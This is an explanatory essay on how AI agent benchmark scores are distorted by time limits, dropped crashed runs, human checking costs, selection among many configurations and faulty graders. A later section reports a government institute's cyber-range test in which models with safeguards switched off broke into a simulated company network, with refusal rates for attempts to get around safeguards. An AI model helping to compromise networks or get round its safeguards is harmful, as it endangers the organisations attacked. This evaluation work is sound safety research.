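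Buchanan and colleagues then allowed some agents up to 32 times the original time limit. Under the original limit, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher in OpenAI's Codex harness than in Terminus-2, the benchmark's standard harness. The extra time closed most of that gap, so much of the apparent difference in ability was due to speed. For GPT-5.4 mini, the gap fell from 30 points to 5.

The smaller open models completed more tasks as the time limit rose, then levelled off below the stronger models. Someone who reads only the score at the normal limit can't tell whether a weak agent needs another hour or could never solve the task.

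For Terminal-Bench 4.0, the maintainers followed Anthropic's method of running tasks with ample spare capacity, then choosing settings that did not affect the results. They gave every task an eight-hour time limit, which the strongest models rarely or never reach. Timeouts and errors were less common than in version 3.0, and most of the remaining errors were refusals or answers that exceeded the model's length limit.

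The benchmark gives an agent that takes seven hours the same credit as one that takes ten minutes. This makes it a better test of what agents can eventually do, but a user who needs the result before a meeting would also want to see the running time.

### Dropping runs that crashed

In their analysis of why agents fail, Buchanan and colleagues excluded about 27% of runs because infrastructure errors had ended them. These errors included login failures, interruptions at the model's provider and crashes of the test environment. The researchers kept runs that timed out and graded whatever the agent had finished by then, and 11.8% of these graded runs passed.

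Evaluators have good reason to drop such runs, since an expired password on the evaluator's account is not evidence about the agent. But dropping so many can change a score a lot. Suppose 44 of 100 runs succeed, 29 fail and 27 crash. The success rate is 60% if the evaluator drops the crashes and 44% if the evaluator counts them as failures. It would have been 71% if every crashed run had succeeded.

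Excluding crashed runs from the success rate assumes that they would have succeeded as often as the rest. In Anthropic's experiment, preventing most memory crashes hardly raised the success rate, which suggests that those runs would have succeeded less often. Agents are also most likely to run out of memory on the heaviest tasks and when they use the most wasteful strategies, so excluding those runs can make an agent look better than it is.

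Published studies treat infrastructure errors differently. Vats and Golev count them as failures, while Liu and Han exclude them, so their success rates would differ even if their agents performed identically.

The cause of each crash is a better guide than either rule. If the evaluator's own equipment failed, running the task again removes noise. If the agent exceeded a memory limit that users would also face, the crash is part of its performance, and a rerun would give it an extra attempt. Interruptions at the model's provider would affect users too, although perhaps less often than they affect an evaluator who starts thousands of runs at once. When the records don't show the cause, the evaluator can publish the range, which was 44% to 71% in the example.

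### From success rate to net value

Even a full count of computing costs can leave out the cost of having people check the work. OpenAI reported in 2025 that models completed the office tasks in its GDPval test roughly 100 times faster and more cheaply than experts. Axios noted in *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025) that this comparison covered only the models' running time and fees, not the human input that real use requires.

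A simple formula includes both:

net value per task = success rate × value of a success − running cost − cost of human checking

*UpBench* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula with a single term for all costs, while *READY or Not* (2026) separates the agent's cost from the cost of the people overseeing it. The running cost has to include failed attempts.

Suppose a completed booking change is worth $10 and staff time costs 50 cents a minute. One agent is expensive to run but leaves a clear record that takes one minute to check. Another is cheap to run, but checking its record takes five minutes.

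| | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 92% | 84% |
| Average value earned | $9.20 | $8.40 |
| Running cost | $2.50 | $0.20 |
| Net value before checking | $6.70 | $8.20 |
| Human checking | $0.50 | $2.50 |
| Net value | $6.20 | $5.70 |

The first agent leads on success rate, falls behind after running costs, and leads again after checking.

Yi and colleagues also give the task value at which two options are equally good:

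break-even value = difference in cost / difference in success rate

Without checking, the first agent costs $2.30 more and succeeds 8 percentage points more often, so it is the better choice only for tasks worth more than $28.75. With checking, it costs just 30 cents more, and the threshold falls to $3.75.

The same calculation applies to human help. In Yi and colleagues' test on 322 simple freelance jobs, one round of expert feedback raised Claude Sonnet 4's completion rate from 39.8% to 51.2%. If the feedback and second attempt cost an average of $10 per job, they would pay off only for jobs worth more than about $87.

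Review and remaining errors can also cost more than the agent saves. *Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?* (2026) works through a design in which each case saves $2.00, costs $1.80 to review and still leaves an average loss of $0.30 from errors. The business loses $0.10 per case, so handling more cases increases the total loss. It would break even if reviewing a case cost $1.70.

The formula needs two adjustments in many workplaces. First, if staff complete every task the agent fails, a success is worth the labour it saves, which may be much less than the value of the task. Second, some wrong results will pass the check. *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026) counts the loss from these separately, so a harness that catches more wrong results can be worth its cost even if it doesn't complete more tasks.

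## Selection: correcting the best score among many

Extra attempts can inflate a score even when each task gets only one attempt per run. A team might run a whole benchmark with ten different prompts and publish the best score without mentioning the other nine. Each of these runs is a trial, meaning a configuration or run that the team tried and could have reported. If the ten prompts are equally good, the published score will usually be above the agent's true level, because the team picked its luckiest run.

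Finance researchers know this problem well. Harvey (2015) gives an example of 200 return series, randomly generated with an average return of zero. One of them looks like a trading strategy with steady gains and a Sharpe ratio (average return divided by its variability) of 1, which would impress many investors.

### How high luck can reach

Suppose N strategies have no skill, and each one's measured result is an independent random draw from the same bell curve. The more strategies there are, the higher the best draw will tend to be. Yeats (2015), in *The Perils of Unfettered In-Sample Backtesting*, explains an approximation for the average height of the best draw, and credits it to Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*:

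M(N) ≈ (1 − γ) × Z⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γ × Z⁻¹(1 − 1/(N × e))

M(N) is the expected maximum, in standard deviations above the average. Z⁻¹(p) is the point on the standard bell curve with a share p of all draws below it. The constants are γ ≈ 0.577 and e ≈ 2.718.

For ten trials, the two points are Z⁻¹(0.9) = 1.28 and Z⁻¹(0.963) = 1.79. The formula gives 0.423 × 1.28 + 0.577 × 1.79 = 1.57, so the best of ten equal trials scores on average 1.57 standard deviations too high.

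Over y years of data, the annual Sharpe ratio of a strategy without skill varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√y. The best of N such strategies therefore has an expected Sharpe ratio of M(N)/√y.

| Trials | M(N) | Best Sharpe ratio, one year of data | Best Sharpe ratio, five years of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.57 | 1.57 | 0.70 |
| 100 | 2.53 | 2.53 | 1.13 |
| 1,000 | 3.26 | 3.26 | 1.46 |

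Harvey's statistics imply a record of about 8.5 years. For 200 trials over that period, the formula gives a Sharpe ratio of 0.95, so the best of 200 worthless strategies would show a Sharpe ratio of about 1.

Yeats also rearranges the formula to find how much data a researcher needs. The record must cover at least 2.53², or 6.4, years to keep the expected best Sharpe ratio among 100 worthless strategies down to 1. Even then, a worthless strategy can easily exceed 1 by chance.

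### The deflated Sharpe ratio

Investors often correct for selection by halving every backtested Sharpe ratio. Harvey and Liu (2015), in *Backtesting*, warn that this can penalize strategies with high Sharpe ratios too much, and propose a discount that accounts for how many tests researchers have run. Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, correct for both the number of trials and the shape of the return distribution.

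Their measure builds on the probabilistic Sharpe ratio, which estimates how likely it is that a strategy's true Sharpe ratio exceeds a chosen bar, SR*. López de Prado (2017), in *The Sharp Razor*, gives the formula:

probability = Z( (SR − SR*) × √(n − 1) / √(1 − g₃ × SR + (g₄ − 1)/4 × SR²) )

Z converts a number of standard deviations into a probability. As fynance's *deflated_sharpe_ratio*, a page of software documentation, explains, the deflated version sets the bar at the expected maximum from N trials:

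SR* = √V × M(N)

| Term | Meaning | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| SR | The chosen strategy's measured Sharpe ratio per period, not annualized | A higher value raises the probability |
| N | Number of trials | More trials raise the bar |
| V | Variance of the Sharpe ratios across trials, so √V is their spread | A wider spread raises the bar |
| n | Number of returns in the record | A longer record reduces the uncertainty |
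| g₃ | Skewness, which is negative when extreme losses outweigh extreme gains | Negative skewness increases the uncertainty |
| g₄ | Kurtosis, which is 3 for a bell curve and higher when extreme returns are more common | Higher kurtosis increases the uncertainty |

Skewness and kurtosis matter because a strategy can earn small, steady gains for years before a large loss. López de Prado's example is a fund with 24 monthly returns and a monthly Sharpe ratio of 0.458, or 1.59 a year. If its returns followed a bell curve, the probability that its true ratio is above zero would be 98.2%. Its actual returns had a skewness of −2.4 and a kurtosis of 10.2, which lowers the probability to 91.3%. A third year of similar returns would raise it to 95.3%.

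These figures apply if the fund's manager tried only one strategy. If the manager had tried ten strategies whose monthly Sharpe ratios had a spread of 0.2, the bar would rise from zero to 0.2 × 1.57 = 0.31, and the probability would fall to 66%. With 100 strategies, the bar would be 0.51, which is higher than the fund's own ratio, and the probability would be 44%. The same returns are much weaker evidence of skill if the manager discarded 99 other strategies.

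### Choosing on one half, ranking on the other

A researcher who has kept the results of every trial can also check directly whether picking the trial with the best score helps. In *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting*, Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014) put the results in a table with one column per trial and one row per period, then divide the rows into an even number of equal blocks.

With four blocks, A to D, the researcher finds the best trial on A and B, looks up its rank among all trials on C and D, and repeats this for the other five ways of choosing two blocks. The probability of backtest overfitting is the share of splits in which the best trial on one half ranks below the median on the other. Bailey and colleagues recommend 16 blocks in most cases, which gives more than 12,000 splits.

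The probability is around 50% if the winner was just lucky, because its rank on the other half is then more or less random, and close to zero if the winner is truly better. Bailey and colleagues suggest 5% as a customary limit.

They tested the method on 1,000 days of random prices, searching 8,800 rules for trading on particular days of the month. The best rule had a Sharpe ratio of 1.27. A test that did not account for the search gave a less than 1% chance that the rule's true ratio was below zero, but the probability of overfitting was 55%. When they added a real monthly pattern to the prices, the best Sharpe ratio rose only slightly, to 1.54, but the probability of overfitting fell to 13%.

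The expected-maximum formula gives a best Sharpe ratio of about 1.9 for 8,800 independent rules over four years. The actual best was 1.27, probably because many of the rules were nearly the same. For example, holding a stock for four days or five gives similar returns, so the 8,800 rules amount to far fewer independent trials.

Bailey and colleagues point out that the probability of overfitting can be high even when the chosen strategy is good, because every trial may be skilful and none clearly better than the rest. If ten prompts all raise an agent's success rate from 60% to 70%, which one scores best is a matter of luck, but the improvement is real. A researcher can also artificially lower the probability by adding trials that are bound to fail, since the winner will easily outrank them on both halves.

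### Ten configurations on SWE-bench Verified

To apply the expected-maximum formula, an evaluator needs to know how much agents' scores vary by chance. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured this in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, using the 500 bug-fixing tasks of SWE-bench Verified. They combined three open models, two harnesses and two temperature settings into 12 configurations and ran each on the full benchmark ten times, for a total of 60,000 task attempts.

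The standard deviation of a configuration's score across its ten runs ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 percentage points, with a median of 1.5. The gap between its best and worst runs ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points. With one harness, Qwen3-32B scored from 19.8% to 25.2%, even at temperature zero, which in theory removes randomness from the model's output. But small rounding differences on the servers can change a word, which can change everything after it. On one task, two runs were identical for 93 tokens. Then one searched a single file and failed, while the other searched the whole directory and fixed the bug.

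Now suppose a team tries ten configurations that would all solve 60% of the tasks on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The best of the ten will score on average:

60 + 1.5 × 1.57 = 62.4%

The team would report a gain of 2.4 points that doesn't exist. An exact calculation gives 2.3, because the formula slightly overestimates the gain when there are few trials. With 100 configurations, the false gain would be 3.8 points.

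Running the winner again removes this bias if the team reports only the new score, because luck in the new run didn't affect which configuration the team chose. The team could also run all ten configurations nine times each and compare their averages, which reduces the standard deviation to 0.5 points and the false gain to 0.8 points.

Repeated runs also make real gains easier to detect. At a standard deviation of 1.5 points, Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that each agent needs about nine runs for an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point difference. Detecting a 1-point difference takes 36 runs, and detecting a 5-point difference takes two.

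### Shared tasks and similar configurations

Rerunning the same tasks shows only part of the luck in a score. The 500 tasks are a sample of the bugs an agent could face, and another configuration might have scored higher on a different sample. Estimates of how the agent will do on new bugs must also account for this variation.

Some of the luck in the choice of tasks affects every configuration equally. If the sample happens to be easy, all ten scores rise together, which gives none of them an advantage. Let σ be the standard deviation of each score, including luck in the choice of tasks, and let ρ be the correlation between the scores of any two configurations. For equally good configurations:

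expected excess of the best score = σ × √(1 − ρ) × M(N)

Suppose the choice of tasks raises σ from 1.5 to 2.2 points, and ρ is 0.4. The best of ten then scores 2.7 points too high on average. An evaluator who ignored the choice of tasks would estimate 2.4, and one who included it but assumed the scores were independent would estimate 3.5.

Similar configurations have a higher ρ because they tend to pass and fail the same tasks. But however similar they are, the excess in this example can't fall below 2.4 points, because the scores of even ten runs of the same prompt vary independently by chance, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points.

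The correlation is hard to estimate. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, examined five versions of a Qwen2.5 model on two question-answering tests. The versions' results had a correlation of about 0.90 across all questions, but 0.46 for the average of the two test scores, which the leaderboard they studied uses to rank models. The smaller test had 9% of the questions but caused 91% of the random variation in this average, because both tests counted equally and a short test gives a noisier score. When Yang and Chen resampled whole subjects in the larger test instead of single questions, the correlation rose to 0.92.

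### How often the leader is really the best

An evaluator with results for each task can avoid estimating the correlation between entries. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) use a bootstrap, which imitates new samples by redrawing from the existing tasks. For SWE-bench Verified, they drew about 268 tasks at random from the 500, allowing repeats, and ranked all 173 entries on that draw. They recorded how far the winner's score on the draw exceeded its score on the full benchmark, averaged this excess over 5,000 draws, and scaled it down to match the full 500 tasks. Every entry is scored on the same draw, so the method preserves any correlation between their scores.

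Two entries tied for first place at 79.2%. Xu and colleagues estimate that this score was 0.9 points too high. The top score rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points. In the redrawn rankings, the two leaders each came first about 30% of the time, and the third-place entry did so 26% of the time. Xu and colleagues put 13 entries in a top group whose order the benchmark can't determine.

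The expected-maximum formula would have given a much larger correction, about 3 points for 13 equal and independent entries with success rates near 79%. Most of the difference probably comes from the shared tasks, and some from the entries not being exactly equal.

Xu and colleagues also checked their correction by choosing the winner on half of a benchmark's tasks and scoring it on the other half, similar to the test for backtest overfitting. Across 14 benchmarks, the correction reduced the average error in the winner's score from 2.38 points to 0.73. It covers only selection among published entries, so it cannot account for runs that a team tried but did not publish.

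*The Leaderboard Lottery* estimates how often the top entry is truly the best, using simulations modelled on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranks open models on question-answering tests. The reported winner was the best model only 0% to 58% of the time, depending on the test. The paper proposes replacing the single winner with a set of plausible winners that contains the true best at least 95% of the time. The method redraws the questions many times and keeps every model that could be the best after allowing for luck in all the comparisons together. The sets contained 8 to 35 models.

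A set of 35 models is not very useful for picking one, but a reader can choose the cheapest or fastest model in it without clear evidence of losing accuracy.

An inflated record also makes real progress harder to see. Møllersen and Holsbø (2023), in *Accounting for multiplicity in machine learning benchmark performance*, imagine 1,000 independent classifiers, each with a true accuracy of 90%. On a test of 3,000 items, the best of them is expected to score 91.7%. A new classifier with a true accuracy of 91.05% would be better than all of them by a margin that researchers would normally call significant, but it would have only a 10% chance of scoring above 91.7%.

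A larger test reduces the problem. With 10,000 items, the expected best score is 91.0%, while with 1,000 it is 92.9%.

### Private variants and hidden tests

Companies may also test versions of a model that never appear on a leaderboard. The best-known evidence comes from *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025). According to Yang and Chen, it found that Meta privately tested 27 variants of Llama 4 on a platform that compares models head-to-head, and released the best.

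A company can sensibly test many variants before a release, but publishing the same score it used to choose the winner introduces bias. If 27 equally good variants ran on SWE-bench Verified, and their scores varied independently with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the best score would be about 3 points too high. But the scores of variants of one model are usually correlated. In Yang and Chen's illustrations, 27 correlated variants increase the lead needed to be convincing by the same amount as 5 to 19 independent ones would.

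Outsiders rarely know how many variants a company tried, so Yang and Chen calculated how many it could have tried before its published lead stopped being convincing. They audited 394 claims on the Open LLM Leaderboard that one model was better than the model directly below it. In 391 cases, the lead was too small to be convincing even if the company had tested only one variant. One of the remaining three leads would also be unconvincing if the company had tried three or more.

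A hidden test can show how much a public ranking depends on luck. In the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge, 149 teams registered to build agents for industrial maintenance, and the organizers scored the best entries on 11 public and 11 hidden scenarios. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (Patel, Shyalika and colleagues, 2026) reports a rank correlation of −0.13 between public and hidden scores in the part of the contest about carrying out plans. The public leader's score fell from 72.7% on the public scenarios to 45.5% on the hidden ones, while two teams rose from 45.5% to 63.6%.

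The correlation of −0.13 is uncertain because only 13 entries reached this stage. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026), a later paper with the same lead author, gives an uncertainty range from −0.64 to 0.45 and calls the result only suggestive. In the planning part of the contest, which had 20 entries, the correlation was 0.69.

Eleven scenarios are also far too few to rank teams reliably. If an agent solves 55% of such scenarios on average, its score on a random 11 has a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points, so even a team that submitted only once could easily move several places up or down. The hidden scenarios also involved different types of equipment, so part of the change may reflect how well the agents handled unfamiliar machines.

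Selection may do less harm to rankings than to scores. Møllersen and Holsbø cite a study in which researchers built new versions of two long-used image-recognition tests. Accuracy fell by around 10%, but the best methods kept their order. They also cite an analysis of contests on the website Kaggle that found little evidence of overfitting to public scores, though they think several of its results do suggest it.

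### How well the corrections carry over

Calculating the deflated Sharpe ratio requires the number of trials, but published backtests almost never include it either, according to Bailey and colleagues. *A Data Science Solution to the Multiple-Testing Crisis in Financial Research* (2019) argues that the key remedy is to disclose the discarded results. For agents, those would include the scores for every prompt, model setting and harness version the team tested on the benchmark, and for any full run it repeated because the first score was disappointing.

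In the deflated Sharpe ratio, V, the variance of scores across trials, includes real differences between strategies as well as luck. If a team tries five good prompts and five terrible ones, the scores will be far apart and the threshold for the best score will be too high. An agent evaluator can avoid this by running the same configuration several times and using only the variation between those runs, which a trader can't do because a past market period can't be rerun.

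Skewness and kurtosis are unnecessary for a simple success rate, because the rate and the number of tasks determine how much the score varies between random samples of tasks. They matter if the score is net value. An agent that earns $10 on most bookings but occasionally loses $400 by cancelling the wrong ticket has the same pattern of returns as a fund with rare, large losses, and a short test may not include any of those losses.

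A strict correction can also reject real improvements. Suppose that one of the team's ten configurations really is 2 points better than a baseline whose true score is known. A deflated test at 95% confidence would require a lead of:

2.4 + 1.64 × 1.5 = 4.8 points

With one run, the better configuration would have only a 3% chance of clearing this bar. With nine runs per configuration, the bar falls to 1.6 points and the chance rises to 78%. The deflated bar is also stricter than necessary, because if all ten configurations were equal to the baseline, the best single run would beat the baseline by at least 3.9 points only 5% of the time. A team that can afford only one run should therefore treat a failed test as inconclusive, especially if the change is cheap and easy to reverse.

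### An agent that sees the answers

These corrections remove only the part of a score that comes from luck. Bailey and colleagues warn that their method does not check whether a backtest used the right trading costs or only information available at the time. The deflated Sharpe ratio does not check this either. A strategy that uses tomorrow's prices can earn high returns every day in a backtest, and a long record of such returns counts as strong evidence of skill under the formula.

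An agent benchmark score can also remain too high after a correction for selection. Qwen3-Coder Next's score fell 14.4 points when Gupta and colleagues removed later changes from the SWE-Bench Pro repositories. Subtracting 2.4 points for selection among ten configurations would still leave its public score 12 points too high.

Trying many configurations can make this kind of error more likely. A team comparing prompts for Qwen3.6 27B on the public repositories would naturally choose the one with instructions to study a file's history, whose 15-point lead is far too large to be luck. Splitting the tasks in half would not expose the problem, because the repositories for both halves contain the developers' fixes.

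## When a frictionless score is the right measure

Leaving friction out of a test is not always a mistake, because it depends on what the reader wants to learn from the score. The case against frictionless scores runs as follows:

1. People read the score as a prediction of how the agent will perform in use.
2. The test leaves out frictions that exist in use.
3. Those frictions lower the agent's performance.
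4. The score therefore overstates how the agent will perform.

The conclusion follows if the three premises are true and the test is otherwise accurate. But each premise is false for some benchmarks, and many benchmarks are inaccurate in other ways.

### Testing what a model could do

Some tests measure what a system could do under favourable conditions, and their scores are not meant as predictions. Safety evaluators need such tests for dangerous abilities. Suppose a model fails to break into a company's network only because its safeguards make it refuse or its harness keeps crashing. If someone later gets around the safeguards or repairs the harness, the company will face the model's full ability. An upper-bound evaluation removes such obstacles to estimate the most the model could achieve.

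The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published an example in December 2026. AISI uses cyber ranges, simulated networks where a model must plan and carry out a long attack by itself. Zero Energy, its hardest range so far, imitates the network of a company doing sensitive research. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the aim was to learn whether models could find their own way through a carefully designed network with no planted route.

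AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models compromised the network in every completed run and that the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) gives the counts as 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra, whose twelfth run was not completed because of an unrelated infrastructure fault.

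AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and no security team was watching the network. A setup error also gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. They had no login details, but in effect they began as attackers with a foothold inside the company. Other conditions probably made the task harder.

| Condition in the test | Likely effect on success | When it could hold in real use |
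|---|---|---|
| Safeguards off | Raises it | Someone gets around them |
| No security team responding | Raises it | The target has nobody on duty |
| Extra access at the start | Raises it | The attacker is already inside |
| Small network, no cloud systems or real users | Unclear, with fewer ways in but less to navigate | The target is unusually simple |
| No internet access | Probably lowers it | The attacker's machine is cut off |
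| No human help | Probably lowers it | The attacker leaves the model alone |

Twelve successes in 12 independent runs are strong evidence of ability under these conditions, implying a true success rate of at least 78% at the 95% confidence level. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI believes the result supports OpenAI's rating of both models as "Critical", the top level of cyber risk in the company's safety framework.

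The test doesn't show whether the models could avoid detection, keep their access or cause damage on a defended network. It also can't show how often they would break in from outside, because the setup error gave them a head start. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version. The result also doesn't describe the public service, where the safeguards are on.

### A floor and an upper bound

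The success rate is probably an upper bound on what an unaided model would achieve against a well-defended company, because the test removed several obstacles. It may still understate the models' ability, which is the sense in which AISI describes the result as "a floor, not a ceiling". *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that a better harness, a bigger budget or a person guiding the model could all improve the results.

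Success in such a test is therefore much stronger evidence than failure, because one success proves that a model can do the task under those conditions, while a failure may only mean that the evaluator didn't find the right setup. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, but AISI notes that more time, more tokens or different prompts might have changed the result. Evaluators who want to rule out a dangerous ability first have to give the model every reasonable advantage.

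Which frictions to remove depends on who could remove them later. Safeguards are an obvious candidate for removal because they are imperfect. When OpenAI tested attempts to get around its cyber safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. At that rate, 8.5% of such requests would still get through. OpenAI also monitors accounts, so a request that gets through does not amount to a successful attack. A forecast of misuse through the public service should account for these protections, but an upper bound should not depend on them.

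A security team is different because attackers can't switch it off. Testing without one gives a reasonable estimate of how often attacks succeed against an unmonitored target, but probably an overestimate for a well-guarded one. Running the test with and without defenders would measure how much they help.

Readers may treat a test result as a forecast even when the test's designers want an upper bound. According to Constantin's headline, GPT-6.2 Astra beat the test in five hours, but that was the fastest of 12 runs. The median was 15.4 hours, and even that was without active defenders or safeguards. The first premise is about how people use a score, so it holds when a company advertises an upper-bound result as typical performance, whatever the designers intended.

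### Frictions that don't exist or don't hurt

A missing friction only matters if users will encounter it. A paused clock, for example, matters a great deal in an auction but hardly at all in bug fixing. Evaluators therefore have to check the second premise for each use, and listing everything a benchmark leaves out is not enough to show that its score is too high.

Friction doesn't always lower performance either. DeepSeek earned a higher trading return under Xue's stressed setting, which is an exception to the third premise. The exception is limited because a blocked trade can save an agent from a bad decision, but a failed booking call rarely improves a booking. For most tasks with a definite goal, it is reasonable to expect frictions to lower the average success rate until a test shows otherwise.

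### Obstacles that only the test contains

Benchmarks also create obstacles that users would never face, and these lower scores. Leave aside look-ahead, lucky selection and undeserved passes, all of which raise scores. Then:

score − performance in use = loss from real frictions − loss from faults in the test

Suppose an agent passes 70% of tasks, and the grader wrongly rejects correct work on another 6%. The agent then actually completes 76% of tasks under the test's ideal conditions. If real frictions lower that rate by 4 points, the agent will complete 72% of such tasks in use, and the frictionless score of 70% is too low. If they lower it by 15 points, the agent will complete 61%, and the score is too high.

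OpenAI's February 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified shows how large the loss from faults can be. OpenAI audited the 138 of 500 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked the faults they flagged.

The reviewers found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of at least 59.4% of the 138 problems, or about 82. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details of the solution that the agent had no way of knowing. For example, one test imported a function called "get_annotation", a name the problem description never mentioned. An agent that fixed the bug correctly but gave the function a different name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out. The tests for one problem covered three bugs, but its description mentioned only one of them. The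 remaining 5.1% had other faults.

Faulty problems are especially likely to be among those a strong model keeps failing, so the 59.4% figure does not apply to the whole benchmark. The 82 problems found faulty make up 16.4% of all 500, but the true share could be higher because OpenAI did not audit 362 of them.

These faults would do much less harm at work. A colleague reviewing the fix would normally accept any sensible function name or ask for a different one. Someone who needed three bugs fixed would mention all three or ask for the other two later. So an agent that fails these problems could still be useful to a programmer.

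But faulty problems don't necessarily lower a score by 16.4 points. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't clearly specify, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the software's release notes. If memory explains all 31 successes, it added 6.2 points to the model's score. OpenAI also got GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash to reproduce fixes or exact details of some problems. Faulty tests lower the score and memorized answers raise it, and nobody knows how closely the two effects cancel out.

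### Correct work marked wrong

Similar faults affect benchmarks for computer-use agents, which operate websites and desktop programs. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) examined 150 runs that five benchmarks had recorded as failures. They judged 15.3% of these verdicts wrong (95% range 10.4% to 22.0%), because the agent had done the task correctly in 16 runs and the task was broken in another seven.

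| Benchmark | Failures examined | Correct work rejected | Broken tasks | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 | 21.7% |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 0 | 5 | 21.7% |
| OSWorld | 57 | 8 | 2 | 17.5% |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | 0 | 13.0% |
| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

In one WebArena task, the agent correctly listed five book recommendations, but the grader rejected its answer. An OSWorld task required the agent to report the battery percentage of a simulated computer that had no battery information. WorkArena, which checks records and fields in business software, had no detected errors. The samples are too small to rank the benchmarks, but they suggest that grading is less reliable when a task has many acceptable answers or solutions.

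Deciding what counts as a wrong verdict also takes judgement. Two language models labelled every run, and two groups of people reviewed the 74 runs on which the models disagreed and 30 on which they agreed. On these 104 runs, the share of verdicts judged wrong ranged from 7.7% by one model to 20.2% by one group.

If 10.7% of an agent's failures are really successes, a score of 60% should be about 64%, and a score of 20% should be nearly 29%. But Dong and colleagues examined only failures. Some recorded successes are probably wrong too, as they were for the do-nothing agent in tau-bench, so this correction may raise scores too much.

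Faulty tasks also make up a larger share of failures as agents improve. Suppose eight of 100 tasks reject every correct solution. An agent that fails 40 of the other 92 tasks has 48 failures, and the faulty tasks account for 17% of them. If a better agent fails only five of the other tasks, the faulty ones account for 62% of its 13 failures. This may partly explain why OpenAI found faults in most of the problems that o3 struggled with, although the two audits also covered different benchmarks and counted different kinds of faults. Checking a strong agent's remaining failures may improve the score's accuracy more than adding friction to the test.

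Whether some obstacles should count against an agent depends on what the score is for. Dong and colleagues count an AssistantBench task as broken because one search engine returned an error and another demanded a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to block automated programs. That is sensible when testing whether the agent can find information. But a customer's agent would run into CAPTCHAs too, so someone deciding whether to buy it should count the failure unless a person will be available to solve them.

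### Did people take the same test?

Comparing an agent with people has the same problem because the human baseline may come from different conditions. OpenAI describes the faulty SWE-bench problems as extremely difficult or impossible "even for the most capable model or human". The original developers' fixes passed the tests, but those tests were part of the same code change. Another programmer who saw only the description could fail for the same reason as an agent.

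Suppose people do 90% of tasks correctly and an agent does 80%, but the automatic grader rejects one in ten correct solutions. The agent then scores 72%. If experts grade the human work by hand, people score 90%, and the gap appears to be 18 points instead of 10. If the automatic grader scored both, people would get 81%. Both scores would be too low, but the gap would be nine points, much closer to the true one.

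A human completion time can't replace this comparison. Dong and colleagues note that people typically take about 1.6 hours to complete a task in OSWorld 2.0, a newer version of the desktop benchmark. That figure shows how long the tasks are, but not how often people would pass the grader. Some press reports on Zero Energy made an even less suitable comparison. According to Thesis9, they compared the model's five-hour attack with the five months AISI had spent building the network. The time it takes to build a network doesn't show how long human attackers would need to complete the same attack.

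Even testing people and agents under identical conditions doesn't guarantee a useful comparison, because the same friction can affect them very differently. In Tang and colleagues' tests, for instance, GPT-6 Astra beat inexperienced people on live web tasks, but people beat every agent in the games. A CAPTCHA stops many agents but takes a person a few seconds. Removing it is fair when comparing who can find the information, but not when deciding who should do a job that involves CAPTCHAs.

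### Ability, performance and the gap between them

Much of the disagreement over frictionless scores comes from using one number for three quantities: an agent's ability under ideal conditions, its performance in a specified deployment, and the difference between the two, which is its implementation shortfall.

| Quantity | Who needs it most | Costly misreading |
|---|---|---|
| Ability under ideal conditions | A safety evaluator | Treating a failed test as proof that the ability is absent |
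| Performance in a stated deployment | A buyer | Treating ability as performance |
| Difference between them | A forecaster | Assuming that today's difference will last |

For a safety evaluator, underestimating a model's capability is usually more dangerous than overestimating it. A grader that recognizes only one way to complete an attack could mark a successful attack as a failure, and the developer might then release the model with too little protection. *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, treats the progress of frontier models as a reason for every organisation to reconsider its risks. Organisations can take that advice without knowing how often the models would succeed against them.

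Overestimating the danger also does harm. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards on risky cybersecurity help and extra vetting for people who want broader access, according to Thesis9. If the test had exaggerated the danger, security professionals would face these restrictions for little benefit. That is a good reason to make the test more accurate, but refused requests and paperwork are easier to reverse than a serious attack.

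A buyer usually has more to lose from an overestimate. Suppose each successful case saves a company $4 and each failure costs $16 to put right. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time gains the company an average of $2 per case. If its success rate in use is only 75%, the company loses an average of $1 per case. The break-even rate is 80%, so the company needs to know whether the agent will exceed that rate in its own deployment. It can't tell this from a frictionless score above 80%, though such a score may justify a small trial.

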